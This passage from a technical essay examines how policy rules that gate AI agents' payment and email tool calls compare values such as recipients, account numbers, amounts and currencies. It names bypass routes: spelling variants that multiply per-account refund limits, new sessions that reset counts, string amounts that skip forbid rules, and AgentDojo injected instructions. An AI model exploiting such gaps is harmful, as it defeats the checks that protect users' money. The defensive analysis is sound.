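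| False mismatch: "anna.ruiz@…" and "Anna.Ruiz@…" | The user confirmed "anna.ruiz@…". The rule refuses a payment to "Anna.Ruiz@…". It blocks too much. | The user blocked "anna.ruiz@…". A payment to "Anna.Ruiz@…" goes through. The rule misses the case it exists for. |

Errors that block too much are easy to notice, because the agent receives an error and the user doesn't get what they asked for. Errors that permit too much leave a payment in the log that looks like any other. For payments it is therefore usually right to lean toward refusal, which means strict matching in the permit rule and loose matching in the forbid rule. (For an agent that has to shut off a leaking valve, refusal may be the worse error, and the advice reverses.)

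The table also shows why Thaler warns against using indefinite identifiers both to allow and to deny access. Nobody can rule out false matches or missed matches for such identifiers. A canonicalizer that matches too loosely makes the allow rule unsafe, and one that matches too strictly makes the deny rule unsafe.

### What negation does to a comparison

One formula sums up how Dogwood combines permit and forbid rules:

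```
allowed = (permit₁ or permit₂ or …) and not (forbid₁ or forbid₂ or …)
```

Seen this way, a forbid rule is a condition with a "not" in front of it, and the four cases follow from a more general result about negation. Call a canonicalizer c₂ coarser than c₁ if c₂(x) = c₂(y) whenever c₁(x) = c₁(y). Then:

If no comparison in a condition stands under a negation, the condition is true with c₂ whenever it is true with c₁.

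Coarser matching can turn such a condition from false to true, but never from true to false. For a single comparison, this follows from the definition of "coarser". "And" and "or" preserve the property, because the whole can't turn false when its parts only turn from false to true. "For some value", "for all values", "at some earlier step" and "since" are longer combinations of "and" and "or" over values and steps, so they preserve it too. A "not" reverses the direction of the change, and a second "not" restores it. The "if" part of an "if … then" counts as negated, since "if A then B" means "not A, or B". All of this requires any other tests in the condition, such as whether the user said yes, to have the same results under both canonicalizers.

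Before counting negations, the author has to write repeated letters as comparisons. In the payment formula, the letter r appears on both sides of the arrow. The r on the left only takes its value from the current payment, although it seems to be negated. Written out, the rule compares that value with the recipient of an earlier confirmation, and no "not" applies to the comparison.

In any rule, whether a comparison should be strict or loose depends on the number of negations above it, plus one if the rule is a forbid rule. If the total is even, a match helps permit the call, so the comparison should be strict. If the total is odd, a match helps block the call, so the comparison should be loose.

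Looser matching is not always safe in a "forbid" rule, because it can permit more calls when the comparison is in an exception. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* includes a rule for a bank's agent that forbids refunds of more than $500 unless a supervisor has approved that charge in the last 30 minutes. The "unless" clause compares the charge number in the refund with the one in the approval, so loosening that comparison would let an approval of one charge release a refund on another.

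Words such as "different" also contain a negation. Suppose a permit rule requires approval from two different managers. If one manager appears in the trace as both "j.smith" and "J.Smith", strict matching counts two people, so one manager's approvals satisfy the rule. (Dogwood's `count` can't express this rule because it counts events, not distinct people, as AWS notes.) The device limit from Kekatos and colleagues failed for a related reason. It counted distinct pairs of arguments, so coarser matching lowered the count.

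For some conditions, neither looser nor stricter matching is a safe choice. The condition "exactly two approvals of this payment" becomes true when looser matching counts a second approval, and false again when it counts a third.

### A rule with both signs

A user who approves a recipient may later withdraw the approval. The rule for payments then reads: there was an approval for this recipient, and no revocation for this recipient since. AWS publishes a pattern for such rules under the name "continuous precondition". With a recipient added, it becomes:

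```
permit (principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"send_payment", resource)
when temporal {
    !AgentCore::Action::"revoke_recipient"::response{
        eventResource:   resource,
        input.recipient: context.input.recipient
    }
    since within 1h AgentCore::Action::"approve_recipient"::response{
        eventResource:   resource,
        input.recipient: context.input.recipient
    }
};
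```

The exclamation mark means "not". The condition is true if a matching approval completed within the last hour and no matching revocation has completed since. AWS's own example uses the coarsest possible matching. It compares neither customers nor accounts, so a balance lookup for any customer allows a transfer to any account.

The two comparisons of recipients look identical but have opposite signs. Suppose the author can't find out whether the payment service ignores full stops. The agent proposes a payment to anna.ruiz@example.com, and the trace holds one of two histories:

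| History | Keep full stops in both comparisons | Remove full stops in both comparisons | Keep them for approvals, remove them for revocations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| approval of "annaruiz@…" | refuse | allow | refuse |
| approval of "anna.ruiz@…", then revocation of "annaruiz@…" | allow | refuse | refuse |

Keeping full stops gives the right decisions if the service distinguishes the two addresses. If it doesn't, the agent pays a recipient whose approval the user has withdrawn. Removing full stops gives the right decisions if the service ignores them. Otherwise, the agent pays somebody whom the user never approved. The mixed version refuses both payments, which prevents any unauthorized payment, but one of the refusals is wrong whichever way the service works.

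A more sophisticated canonicalizer would not avoid this problem. To err only toward refusal, a canonicalizer must produce no false matches in the approval and no false mismatches in the revocation. A single canonicalizer that meets both requirements must agree with the tool on every pair of values. One canonicalizer is therefore enough if and only if the author knows exactly how the tool compares values.

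One-time approvals are less exposed to errors from looser matching, although they too use matches both to permit and to block. AWS publishes a rule under which a completed transfer uses up the approval before it. If the rule were keyed to a recipient, it would permit a payment when there was an approval for that recipient and no payment to them since. A bad canonicalizer could still apply the approval to the wrong person, but it couldn't let the agent use the approval twice. Both payments would have to match the approval, so they would match each other, and the earlier payment would block the later one. This argument requires matching to be transitive, so it fails for matching by similarity score or within a tolerance.

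### Two relations instead of one

The remedy is to define two relations for each field, a strict one for comparisons where a match helps allow a call and a loose one for comparisons where a match helps block it. The strict relation must have no false matches, and the loose relation must have no false mismatches. Trivial canonicalizers would meet both requirements, but the agent would get very little done. The main task is to bring the two relations closer together while still meeting those requirements. For example, if the service's documentation states that it ignores capitalization, the strict relation should ignore it too.

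An engine that supports only exact comparison can still use both relations if the normalization layer writes two standard forms of each value. The comparisons in the rule then become:

```
in the revocation:  input.recipient_loose:  context.input.recipient_loose
in the approval:    input.recipient_strict: context.input.recipient_strict
```

Dogwood's events carry the inputs that a tool declares, so the tools would have to declare these fields. The layer has to fill them in, because an agent that chose its own `recipient_loose` could avoid every revocation.

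Compilers use a similar pair of relations. Two references in a program are aliases if they refer to the same memory location. Collberg (2011), in *Alias Analysis*, distinguishes pairs that *may* be aliases, because they refer to the same location on at least one path through the program, from pairs that *must* be aliases, because they do so on every path. Consider three lines of C:

```
*q = 5;
*p = 7;
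print(x);
```

The first line stores 5 wherever q points, and the second stores 7 wherever p points. A compiler may replace `print(x)` with `print(5)` only if q definitely points to x and p can't point to x. This condition has the same structure as the revocation rule because it requires that the event establishing the fact definitely concern x and that no later event could concern it. But a cautious compiler produces a slightly slower program, whereas a cautious payment rule blocks payments that the user wants.

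Some of those refusals can go to a person instead. A monitor can treat two values as the same if the strict relation matches them, different if even the loose relation doesn't, and unknown otherwise. Audit logs raise a similar problem, because they lose events when a server fails or a file is corrupted, and two components sometimes have conflicting records of whether an action took place. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* handles incomplete logs by giving each basic statement one of three values: true, false or unknown. A monitor is in much the same position when one canonicalizer gives two addresses the same form and another doesn't.

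The usual three-valued rules are short. The negation of "unknown" is "unknown". An "and" is false if any part is false, true if all parts are true, and otherwise unknown. Applied to a payment to "anna.ruiz@…", with capitals known not to matter and full stops in doubt, they give:

| Earlier events | Approved? | Revoked since? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| approval of "Anna.Ruiz@…" | true | false | allow |
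| approval of "anna.ruiz@…", revocation of "annaruiz@…" | true | unknown | ask a person |
| approval of "annaruiz@…", revocation of "Anna.Ruiz@…" | unknown | true | refuse |
| approval of "annaruiz@…", revocation of "annaruiz@…" | unknown | unknown | ask a person |

In the third row, the doubt about the approval makes no difference because the revocation is enough to require refusal. The fourth row leads to a needless question. If the two spellings belong to one customer, the user has withdrawn the approval, and if they belong to two, the user never approved this one. Refusal is right either way, but the logic evaluates each unknown separately, without accounting for the fact that both depend on whether the spellings match. Evaluating the whole rule once with full stops and once without them removes the need to ask, because both evaluations lead to refusal. However, each independent doubt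 doubles the number of evaluations, so five doubts require 32.

If an engine can only allow or deny a call, software around the agent can ask the person for approval. The software computes the three-valued result and, when it is unknown, shows the person the exact recipient in the payment call. If the person agrees, the software records a new approval with exactly that value. The rule then permits the payment because the new approval matches strictly and comes after any doubtful revocation.

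### Limits that the engine counts per value

Many rules limit how often an agent may do something to one account, customer or file. The bank's agent in AWS's example may attempt no more than three refunds against the same account within an hour. A forbid rule counts the refund requests of the last hour that satisfy this constraint, and it blocks the call if there are more than three:

```
input.account: context.input.account
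```

The count includes the current request, so the rule blocks the fourth attempt.

Suppose a rule allows three refunds per account per hour, and the refund tool ignores hyphens, so "4471-0023" and "44710023" refer to the same account. Under exact equality, each spelling has its own count, so the account can receive six refunds in an hour. An eight-digit number has seven gaps between its digits, and if the tool accepts hyphens in any combination of them, the account has 2⁷ = 128 spellings and can receive 384 refunds. An agent could exceed the intended limit accidentally by varying its formatting, or deliberately by following an attacker's instructions.

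A false match has the opposite effect. If the canonicalizer keeps only the last four digits, accounts 4471-0023 and 9902-0023 share one limit of three refunds an hour, and one customer's refunds can use up the other's allowance. How long the block lasts depends on which attempts count toward the limit. According to the AWS post, denied and failed attempts count, so an agent that keeps trying would keep both customers blocked. According to AWS's documentation, however, a denied call leaves an `error` event, and this rule counts only `request` events. A rule author who relies on either reading should test it.

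Another of the bank's rules permits a transfer only if the agent has verified the caller's identity *for that same account* within the last 15 minutes. A false match there would let a caller who has proved ownership of one account move money out of another. The `account` argument therefore needs strict matching in the identity rule and loose matching in the refund limit.

Looser matching makes a lower limit on a count or sum easier to meet and an upper limit harder to meet. AWS gives an example that permits an action on an account once at least two transfers to it have completed. That comparison should be strict, because extra matches help to reach the threshold. If a permit rule instead requires a total to stay below some amount, extra matches can block the action, so "below" acts as a negation.

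AWS advises authors to name the field that a limit applies to, since "three transfers per hour" could mean three per caller or three per account. They should also specify how to compare that field's values. A second limit that names no field, such as ten refunds an hour in the whole session, is a useful backstop because it doesn't depend on comparing accounts correctly. Neither limit stops a caller who can open new sessions, because the caller supplies the session ID and AWS warns that each new session starts a new count.

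### A missing fact in NOMOS

An engine that compares arguments exactly treats a fact recorded under another spelling as missing. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns written policies into two types of rules for tool calls. A precondition blocks a call until its condition is true, and a prohibition blocks a call while its condition is true. If the relevant fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call, but a prohibition silently lets it pass. The compiler therefore favors preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

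The asymmetry caused a defect when Yu and colleagues adapted their system to AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. A prohibition's condition evaluated to false whenever the argument it read was absent. One such condition, "the recipient is unknown", read only an argument named `recipient`, so it never blocked anything when attached to a tool whose target had another name. They replaced it with a broader condition that checks every argument naming a target and no longer exempts parties in the account's transaction history. They describe the repair as erring toward refusal. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, it reduced successful attacks from 15 of 105 to zero, but the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

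A rule author can use the same idea to remove a negation. The rule can require that a tool such as `get_recipient_status` has just returned "active" for this recipient, instead of requiring that no revocation has occurred. No comparison in the rule is then negated, so strict matching can err only by refusing payments it should allow. The payment service now checks for revocations, using its own way of comparing recipients. This adds one tool call per payment, and the rule can still miss a revocation that arrives between the check and the payment.

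### The gift-card test in Agent-C

A rule can be too loose even if it contains no canonicalizer. The refund rule from Kamath and colleagues, which accepts any payment argument that contains "gift_card", is an example:

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The sign || means "or". The part after it gives the same result for every gift card, as if a canonicalizer had replaced each card's number with the words "gift card". The comparison is un-negated and a match permits the refund, so the loose test can permit refunds that the rule should block. The same test would be reasonable in a forbid rule such as "never move a refund to a gift card", because it would catch every identifier of that form.

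The condition omits the policy's limit to *existing* gift cards, although Kamath and colleagues call it a faithful translation of the policy. Their adversarial tests are unlikely to reveal the omission. In two of them, a customer asks for a refund to something other than the original payment method, but both times it is a PayPal account, which the condition correctly rejects. Two others involve a gift card that isn't in the customer's account, but there the customer wants to change how an order is paid for, which uses a different tool with its own rule.

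The shop's data allows a better test. Kamath and colleagues list a check named `payment_method_works`, which is true if the customer who placed the order has the payment method and can use it. They use it only for changing and exchanging items. If it also covered returns, a rule could require both this check and the gift-card test, and a stranger's card would fail.

### The case for strict matching everywhere

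Some rule authors will prefer, with good reason, to compare every value exactly. Exact equality needs no canonicalizer to write, test and update whenever a tool changes. It is transitive and easy to audit, and it gives attackers no conversion to exploit. An agent can also recover from many refusals by copying the earlier value exactly, which AWS's account-lookup rule requires anyway.

Exact equality is the cautious choice if the engine denies by default and the rules are all permit rules without negations, upper limits or words like "different", because every false mismatch then ends in a refusal. It is no longer cautious once the rule set contains a block list, a revocation or a limit per account. It then lets a blocked recipient through when the recipient is written with different capitalization, and it doubles the refund limit for an account with two spellings.

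Even where strict matching is safe, it blocks some legitimate calls, and how many depends on the tools. It blocks almost none when an agent copies account numbers from a lookup. With the tools in the payment to Anna Ruiz, exact equality blocks every payment, and retrying doesn't help, because the payment tool doesn't accept amounts in the form the confirmation tool stores.

Yu and colleagues describe a banking rule that permits payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill and names only the file that contains the account number. The rule refuses the payment because the user didn't name the account, and no choice of spelling could have prevented that. In the attacked version of the task, the rule also refuses the payment to the attacker's account for the same reason. Looser matching wouldn't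 allow the bill payment and still block the attacker's, since both account numbers reach the agent through data that it reads. The user would have to confirm the account.

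## Comparing amounts of money and currencies

In the payment to Anna Ruiz, the confirmation contains the amount "1,250.00" and the currency "€", while the payment call contains 125000 and "EUR". Converting either amount requires its currency, because a euro is divided into 100 cents and the yen has no smaller unit in use. Money is therefore an exception to the advice that each argument needs its own canonicalizer. The canonicalizer for money takes the amount and currency together and returns a pair, here ("EUR", 125000), and the rule compares these pairs.

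### From a written amount to a standard form

For every field that holds an amount, the rule's author first has to record its locale (the regional convention for commas, periods and spaces in numbers), whether it counts euros or cents, and where its currency comes from. The canonicalizer then takes four steps:

1. It parses the value as an exact decimal number under the declared locale, and refuses a value that doesn't fit.
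2. It attaches the currency's three-letter code from ISO 4217, the international standard for currency codes.
3. If the field counts whole units such as euros, it multiplies the number by 10 for each decimal place the currency has. If the field already counts the smallest unit, it leaves the number alone.
4. It refuses the result unless it is a whole number.

Here are six values from fields whose currency is the euro:

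| Value | Declaration for the field | Standard form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "€1,250.00" | English locale, euros | ("EUR", 125000) |
| "1.250,00 €" | German locale, euros | ("EUR", 125000) |
| 1250.0 | number, euros | ("EUR", 125000) |
| "1250" | string, euros | ("EUR", 125000) |
| 125000 | integer, cents | ("EUR", 125000) |
| "1.250" | string, euros, no locale | refuse |

The first five match only because of the middle column. If the field with "1250" were in cents, the same string would mean €12.50. A canonicalizer that accepted either euros or cents would let a confirmation of €1,250 cover a payment of €125,000, since 125000 could mean either amount.

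The string "1.250" means one and a quarter euros in English notation and one thousand two hundred and fifty in German. Some systems accept the English form with three decimals. The payment platform IXOPAY, for example, accepts "15.750 USD" as long as the third decimal is zero. Declaring a locale for the field removes the ambiguity if ordinary software fills it in, but a language model may write a German number in an English field, and the amount will then be misread. It helps to require that any string with a separator also show all the decimals of its currency. In euros, "1,250.00" and "1.250,00" then pass, and "1.250" fails under either locale. This check is weaker for the Kuwaiti dinar, which has three decimals, because "1.250" could be a complete English amount or a German amount whose decimals the model left off.

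Parsers also have to reject separators in the wrong order. A common shortcut for parsing German numbers deletes the periods and turns the comma into a decimal point, which changes "1,250.00" into 1.25.

Currency symbols also need a declaration, because one symbol can stand for several currencies. In the documentation of the payment processor Stripe, the table of minimum charges in *Supported currencies* uses a plain "$" for seven currencies, including the US, Canadian and Hong Kong dollars and the Mexican peso. The canonicalizer should reject "$" unless the field's declaration ties it to one of them.

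### The smallest unit depends on the currency and on the processor

Payment companies call a currency's smallest unit its minor unit. *Currency codes*, from the payment processor Adyen, lists the yen with no decimals, the euro with two and the Kuwaiti dinar with three. An amount of 1000 minor units is therefore ¥1,000, €10.00 or 1.000 dinar. If a rule compared amounts but not currencies, a confirmation of ¥1,000 would also cover a payment of €10 or one dinar.

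ISO 4217 assigns the decimals, but some processors depart from it, and not always in the same direction. The integer 1000 buys these amounts:

| Currency | Sent to Stripe | Sent to Adyen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ugandan shilling | 10 | 1,000 |
| Chilean peso | 1,000 | 10 |
| Indonesian rupiah | 10 | 1,000 |
| Icelandic króna | 10 | 10 |

A third processor, Datatrans, treats the króna as having no decimals, so 1000 means 1,000 krónur. The shilling is easy to get wrong because Stripe lists it as a currency without decimals but, under special cases, requires 500 to charge 5 shillings.

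Suppose a user confirms a payment of 1,000 rupiah, and the canonicalizer applies ISO 4217's two decimal places for the rupiah to every field. It converts the confirmed amount to 100000. A call to Adyen with the integer 100000 then matches, but Adyen uses no decimal places for the rupiah, so the match is false and the user pays 100,000 rupiah, a hundred times the confirmed amount.

To fix this, each field's canonicalizer converts the amount twice. It first recovers the amount in whole currency units, using the number of decimals that the field's tool uses, and then produces the standard form from one common table. The amount in the Adyen call becomes 100,000 rupiah and then 10000000, which no longer matches.

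These tables also need maintenance. A GitHub user who asked for Stripe's software libraries to include the list of zero-decimal currencies was told that a fixed list would be wrong for everyone as soon as Stripe added another such currency.

A single payment processor can use different precision for the same currency in charges and payouts. Stripe, for example, charges Hungarian forints with two decimals but pays out only whole forints. If the balance is 10.45 forints, an agent can pay out at most 10, so no payout can satisfy a rule that requires the payout to equal the balance.

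### A limit in the wrong unit

A rule that links two fields of the same tool can work even if its author has the unit wrong, since 125000 equals 125000 whether the amounts are in cents or euros. The same mistake is more likely to break a rule that sets a limit, because the author writes one of the two amounts being compared.

In the bank example in which AWS translates written policies into Dogwood, the compliance document allows refunds of "$2,500 or less". The resulting rule contains this condition:

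```
context.input.amount <= 2500
```

AWS notes that the engine compares the amount in whatever unit the tool uses, and that the document's "$2,500" has to agree with it. The four combinations are:

| The refund tool counts | Limit in the rule | Largest refund allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| dollars | 2500 | $2,500 |
| cents | 250000 | $2,500 |
| cents | 2500 | $25 |
| dollars | 250000 | $250,000 |

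Customers will soon complain about the third row. The fourth looks normal until someone receives a very large refund.

The example doesn't specify the unit of `amount`. The tool's schema only gives its type as `Long`, Cedar's integer type. Cents are more plausible than dollars, because a retail bank's tool that counted whole dollars couldn't refund $19.99. If the unit is cents, the printed rule stops every refund above $25. The bank's other rules would require a supervisor for refunds above $5 instead of $500, and would stop transfers at a total of $500 instead of $50,000.

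Validation can't detect a unit error, because both sides of the comparison are integers. AWS makes the general point that validation shows a policy is well formed and fits the schema, but not that it expresses what its author meant. A field name such as `amount_cents` shows the unit to the author or the model that drafts the rule. Testing the rule with refunds of $2,500.00 and $2,500.01 then shows whether it enforces the limit stated in the document.

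The agent can make the same mistake in the other direction. If it sends 1250 to a tool that takes amounts in cents, the payee gets €12.50 instead of €1,250. Stripe's €0.50 minimum charge catches such an error only when the intended amount was below €50. The payment rule catches every such error, because ("EUR", 1250) and ("EUR", 125000) differ.

A rule should require a positive amount unless the tool gives negative amounts a meaning. An amount of −5000 satisfies "at most 2500" and lowers a running total. The bank's cap on transfers adds up the `amount` of every transfer request in the last 12 hours. If the gateway lets through a request for −40000 and the tool then rejects it, the request still counts toward the total, so the agent can move 40,000 more than the cap is meant to allow.

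### How JSON and Cedar hold a number

Tool calls usually use JSON, a text format with a single number type. In JSON, 1250, 1250.0 and 1.25e3 all denote the same number, but many programs read the first as an integer and the other two as binary floating-point numbers. An engine that compares types as well as values may then treat the first as different from the other two. A program that compares the JSON text itself will treat all three as different.

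Binary floating point can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. In the usual 64-bit format, 19.99 times 100 comes to 1998.9999999999998. A canonicalizer that cuts off the fraction gets 1998 cents, while parsing the string "19.99" as a decimal gives 1999, so the rule rejects a correct payment. Rounding to the nearest cent fixes this case but also turns 19.994 into 1999, an amount that step 4 should reject. Parsing the digits in the JSON text directly as a decimal number is safer.

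The same 64-bit format represents every integer only up to 2⁵³, or 9,007,199,254,740,992. The next integer is rounded down to this one, so the two different values compare as equal. This limit hardly matters for amounts in euro cents, where it is about 90 trillion euros, but it does matter for long account numbers stored as numbers and for cryptocurrencies. One ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, divides into 10¹⁸ minor units, so even a payment of 0.01 ether exceeds the limit.

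Sending amounts as strings avoids both problems, provided the canonicalizer parses them before the rule runs. Otherwise "1250.0" and "1250.00" are treated as different values. In Cedar, testing a number and a string for equality returns false, but an ordering test such as `3 < "3"` raises an error, and Cedar skips any policy whose evaluation ends in an error. A forbid rule against refunds above 2500 would therefore not stop a refund whose amount arrived as the string "9000", unless the gateway had already rejected the call for having the wrong type.

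Cedar offers two types for amounts. A `Long` is a 64-bit integer, which can hold about 92 quadrillion euros in cents but only about 9.2 ether in wei. A `decimal` goes up to 922337203685477.5807, according to Cedar. Its four decimal places are enough for dinars, but not for an exchange rate such as 1.08345 or a digital currency with six decimal places. Integers are compared with `<=` and decimals with `.lessThanOrEqual()`, and comparing one type with the other is an error. Since `decimal()` has trouble with values from a request, as the first section explained, integers in minor units are the better choice for ordinary currencies.

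### Amount formats in payment interfaces for agents

Most payment interfaces built for agents represent amounts as integers in minor units. Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), a standard for purchases between shopping agents and merchants, specifies this format in its general guidelines. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment*, which describes how to issue a payment token with a spending limit, specifies it too. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates to record what a user has authorized. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the amount as an integer, such as 27999 for $279.99. An earlier AP2 format used a JSON number in major units, such as 120.0.

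W3C's *Payment Request API*, which lets a web page ask the browser for a payment, instead represents amounts as decimal strings in the currency's main unit, such as dollars rather than cents. It became a finished standard in September 2022, but the working group has since reopened it as a Candidate Recommendation. *PaymentCurrencyAmount.value*, a reference page for web developers, warns that the decimal sign is always a period, so developers must convert amounts typed by users whose locale uses a comma.

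| Interface | €1,250.00 appears as | Currency code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe | 125000 | lowercase |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | 125000 | lowercase |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | 125000 | ISO 4217 code |
| AP2, version 0.2 | 125000 | capitals in the examples |
| AP2, earlier format | 1250.0 | capitals in the examples |
| W3C | "1250.00" | browser converts to capitals |

The differences in the last column alone can make an exact comparison fail. Checkout.com, a payment processor, uses "USD" in an example in the documentation for its own version of the *Agentic Commerce Protocol*, although the protocol asks for lowercase. Converting every code to capitals is harmless because no two ISO codes differ only in case. Draft text for the browser standard, which the reviewer domenic approved, also has the browser convert the currency code to capitals, after rejecting any invalid amount.

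That check covers the form of the number, not how many decimal places the currency uses. Phillips (2021) objected to an example in the standard that showed 5,000 yen as "5000.00", because the yen normally has no fractional part, but added that people sometimes write it that way. The four-step procedure accepts "5000.00" because it equals a whole number of yen, and rejects "5000.50".

AP2's change of unit is a risk for any rule that stays in use after an upgrade. A limit of 200 meant $200 in the earlier format but means $2 in version 0.2. A rule that compares a new payment with an old log entry would see 12000 and 120.0 for the same amount. The canonicalizer should therefore depend on the message version as well as the field.

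Even the current documentation mixes units. AP2 defines the maximum of an amount range as an integer in cents, but the short example below the definition uses 100.50, which would be about one dollar. A longer example on the same page follows the definition, with a maximum of 20000 for a payment of 19900. The total budget constraint has the type "number" and no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. If a wallet wrote a $1,000 budget in cents, as 100000, a verifier that read the figure as dollars would authorize $100,000. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a later copy of AP2's whole manual, still contains the 100.50 example. It also includes a sample checkout with a price of 199.0 and a matching payment of 19900.

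Software libraries add their own conversions. docs.rs' *a2a-ap2 0.3.0* documents a third-party AP2 library whose money type follows the browser standard but stores the amount as a 64-bit binary number instead of a string. The library generates its equality test automatically from the two fields, so "usd" and "USD" count as different currencies.

A rule author has to check which version of a protocol a tool runs. The documentation for the Agentic Commerce Protocol uses the January 30, 2026 interface version as its example, but a newer specification dates from April 17. The protocol powered checkout inside ChatGPT, but Lumar's *ACP*, a vendor's page last verified on November 17, 2026, describes its adoption as receding. Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced the transfer of AP2 to an industry association, so its format may change again.

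### Ceilings, taxes and tips

All of this assumes that the user approved one exact amount. Often the user has approved something else, and then testing for equality is the wrong check, even with a perfect canonicalizer.

The `max_amount` in the Agentic Commerce Protocol is a ceiling. If the user allows $100 and the purchase comes to $89.99, a rule that demands equality refuses it. "At most" can't be an equivalence relation, since 89.99 is at most 100 but 100 is not at most 89.99. The payment rule needs a second variable for the confirmed maximum:

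```
□ ∀r ∀a ∀c ( send_payment(r, a, c) → ∃m ( ◆ confirmed(r, m, c) ∧ a ≤ m ) )
```

The sign ∃ means "for some value of". The recipient and currency must still be equal, and only the amount may be lower. AP2 likewise requires a payment's currency to match its range's currency. Both amounts must be in standard form before the comparison, or the errors with limits return.

Like the original rule, this one lets a single confirmation cover any number of payments. The Agentic Commerce Protocol prevents this by making each allowance single-use. AP2's budget constraint instead keeps a running total, and the next payment must fit within the remaining budget.

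AP2 also shows whether the user approved an exact amount or set constraints on it. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present approves a closed mandate for one finalized purchase, while a user who will be absent approves an open mandate with constraints that the later purchase must meet. A rule can require the amount to equal the one in a closed mandate, or check it against the constraints in an open one. If a system doesn't record this distinction, the confirmation tool should ask whether the user means "exactly €1,250" or "up to €1,250" and store the answer in its own field.

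Taxes and shipping are often added after the user has seen a price. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Schema Reference* describes a shopping cart's totals as estimates, which may be incomplete while the merchant can't yet calculate shipping or tax. Similarly, according to a comment in a library for the Agentic Commerce Protocol on pkg.go.dev, the tax may be missing if the merchant doesn't know the address. If the user approves a cart of €100 and the merchant then adds 21% tax, the payment of €121 fails both an equality check and a ceiling of €100.

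A general allowance of 25% would let the payment through, but it would also let the merchant raise the price by 25%. Such a tolerance also isn't an equivalence relation, as an earlier section showed. The simplest solution is to ask the user for confirmation after checkout, when the total is final. If the user won't be there, the rule can require the price of the goods to equal the approved price and set a separate ceiling for tax and shipping. The rule can limit a tip in the same way, so with a bill of €50 and a maximum tip of 20%, the payment may be at most €60.

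### Exchange rates

Suppose the user confirms $1,350 and the agent proposes a payment of €1,250. At a rate of 1.08 dollars per euro, the two amounts are worth the same. If the rate is 1.10 the next day, $1,350 is worth €1,227.27. A canonicalizer that converted everything to euros at the current rate would give the same confirmed amount a different standard form on each day, so it would not be a function of the value.

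Fixing the date and source of the exchange rate makes currency conversion a function again, but a rate from a newspaper or a central bank still won't reproduce the amount that leaves the account. When Adyen converts a payment, it applies its own reference rate and a fee that depends on the customer's contract. Stripe distinguishes the currencies of the customer's card or account, the charge, and the merchant's payout, and notes that the customer's bank may also charge a fee.

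Rounding also creates false matches. At 160 yen to the euro, ¥1,001 and ¥1,002 both round to €6.26, although a tool that charges yen would treat them as different payments.

Even with more accurate exchange rates, a rule can't determine from the two amounts whether the user agreed to send exactly $1,350 or to have the payee receive exactly €1,250. The agent can instead get a quote from the payment service and show the user both amounts and the quote's expiry time. The rule then requires the payment to have the same quote number, currency and amount as the confirmation, and rejects it if the quote has expired.

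Amounts can be more approximate when checking limits than when checking approvals. If a daily cap in euros covers payments in several currencies, the normalization layer can convert each payment at a rate that deliberately overstates its value in euros. The agent then reaches the cap somewhat early, and ordinary exchange-rate movements don't push its spending over the cap.

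## Comparing email addresses

Converting the recipient to lower case was safe in the payment to Anna Ruiz because the payment service ignores capitals when it looks up a customer. When a tool sends email, the organization that runs the mail server for the domain (the part of the address after the "@") decides which spellings count as the same address.

### Who interprets each half of an address

*RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008), the basic standard for sending email, has different rules for the two parts of an address. The domain is case-insensitive, so example.com and Example.COM are the same. Only the host named in the domain may interpret the local part, which comes before the "@". All other software must treat the local part as case-sensitive, because on some hosts "smith" and "Smith" are different users.

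Few hosts use this freedom. Klensin and Murchison (2026), in *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols*, a draft standard awaiting publication, note that most mail systems treat "smith", "Smith" and "SMITH" as the same. They advise other software to preserve the capitals and to assume that addresses differing only in case probably refer to the same mailbox. That assumption is good enough for a block list, where a match stops a message, but a permit rule needs better evidence, such as the provider's documentation or a test message.

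A participant in an IETF mailing-list discussion, *MDAs*, objected that the rule about local parts has never been true. When a mailing list receives an unsubscribe request, its software must decide whether the address matches one on the list, which means deciding whether capitals matter on another host. A rule about an agent's emails raises the same problem. Its author can't leave the interpretation of every local part to the receiving host, because the engine has to reach a verdict before the message is sent.

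Some mail systems accept a dot at the end of an email address's domain, and Klensin and Murchison recommend removing it. A normalization layer should refuse an incomplete domain rather than try to complete it. Computer science departments used to write addresses such as bob@cs and let their software complete them, but in 1991 .cs became Czechoslovakia's top-level domain, so the same string then pointed there.

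### Plus signs, dots and googlemail.com

Many mail systems let users add a label to their address, a practice called subaddressing. In an example from *RFC 5233* (Murchison, 2008), a message to ken+sieve@example.org goes into the mailbox "sieve" that belongs to the user "ken". A canonicalizer that deletes the plus sign and the label would match this address with ken@example.org.

The plus sign is only one common separator. Murchison also describes addresses that use "#", and others that put the label first, followed by two hyphens. Each site chooses its own convention, so splitting another site's addresses may give wrong results. Even on a system that uses plus signs, the label can change where a message is delivered. One of Murchison's sample filters redirects all mail for "ken+foo" to an address at a different domain.

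Gmail ignores dots in the local part. According to Google's *Dots don't matter in Gmail addresses*, the owner of johnsmith@gmail.com also owns john.smith@gmail.com and every other dotted version, and nobody else can register one. The same page says that dots do change the address for people who use Gmail through work, school or another organization, so a layer can't apply the rule to every domain whose mail Google handles. Mental Floss' *The Dot in Your Gmail Address Doesn’t Matter*, an older article, lists Outlook, Yahoo and iCloud as services that count dots. It adds that Gmail ignores capitals and lets users filter mail with plus signs.

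The domain googlemail.com dates from a time when Google couldn't offer gmail.com addresses in some countries. In 2010 Google let British users switch to the matching gmail.com address, and Bullock (2010), in *Google Mail is becoming Gmail in the UK*, promised that mail to the old address would still arrive. Google (2012) made the same promise in Germany. Both announcements concern accounts that switched from googlemail.com. They don't establish that an account opened at gmail.com also receives mail at googlemail.com, so an author who wants to treat the two domains as equal in a permit rule should test this first.

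### Three canonicalizers on the same addresses

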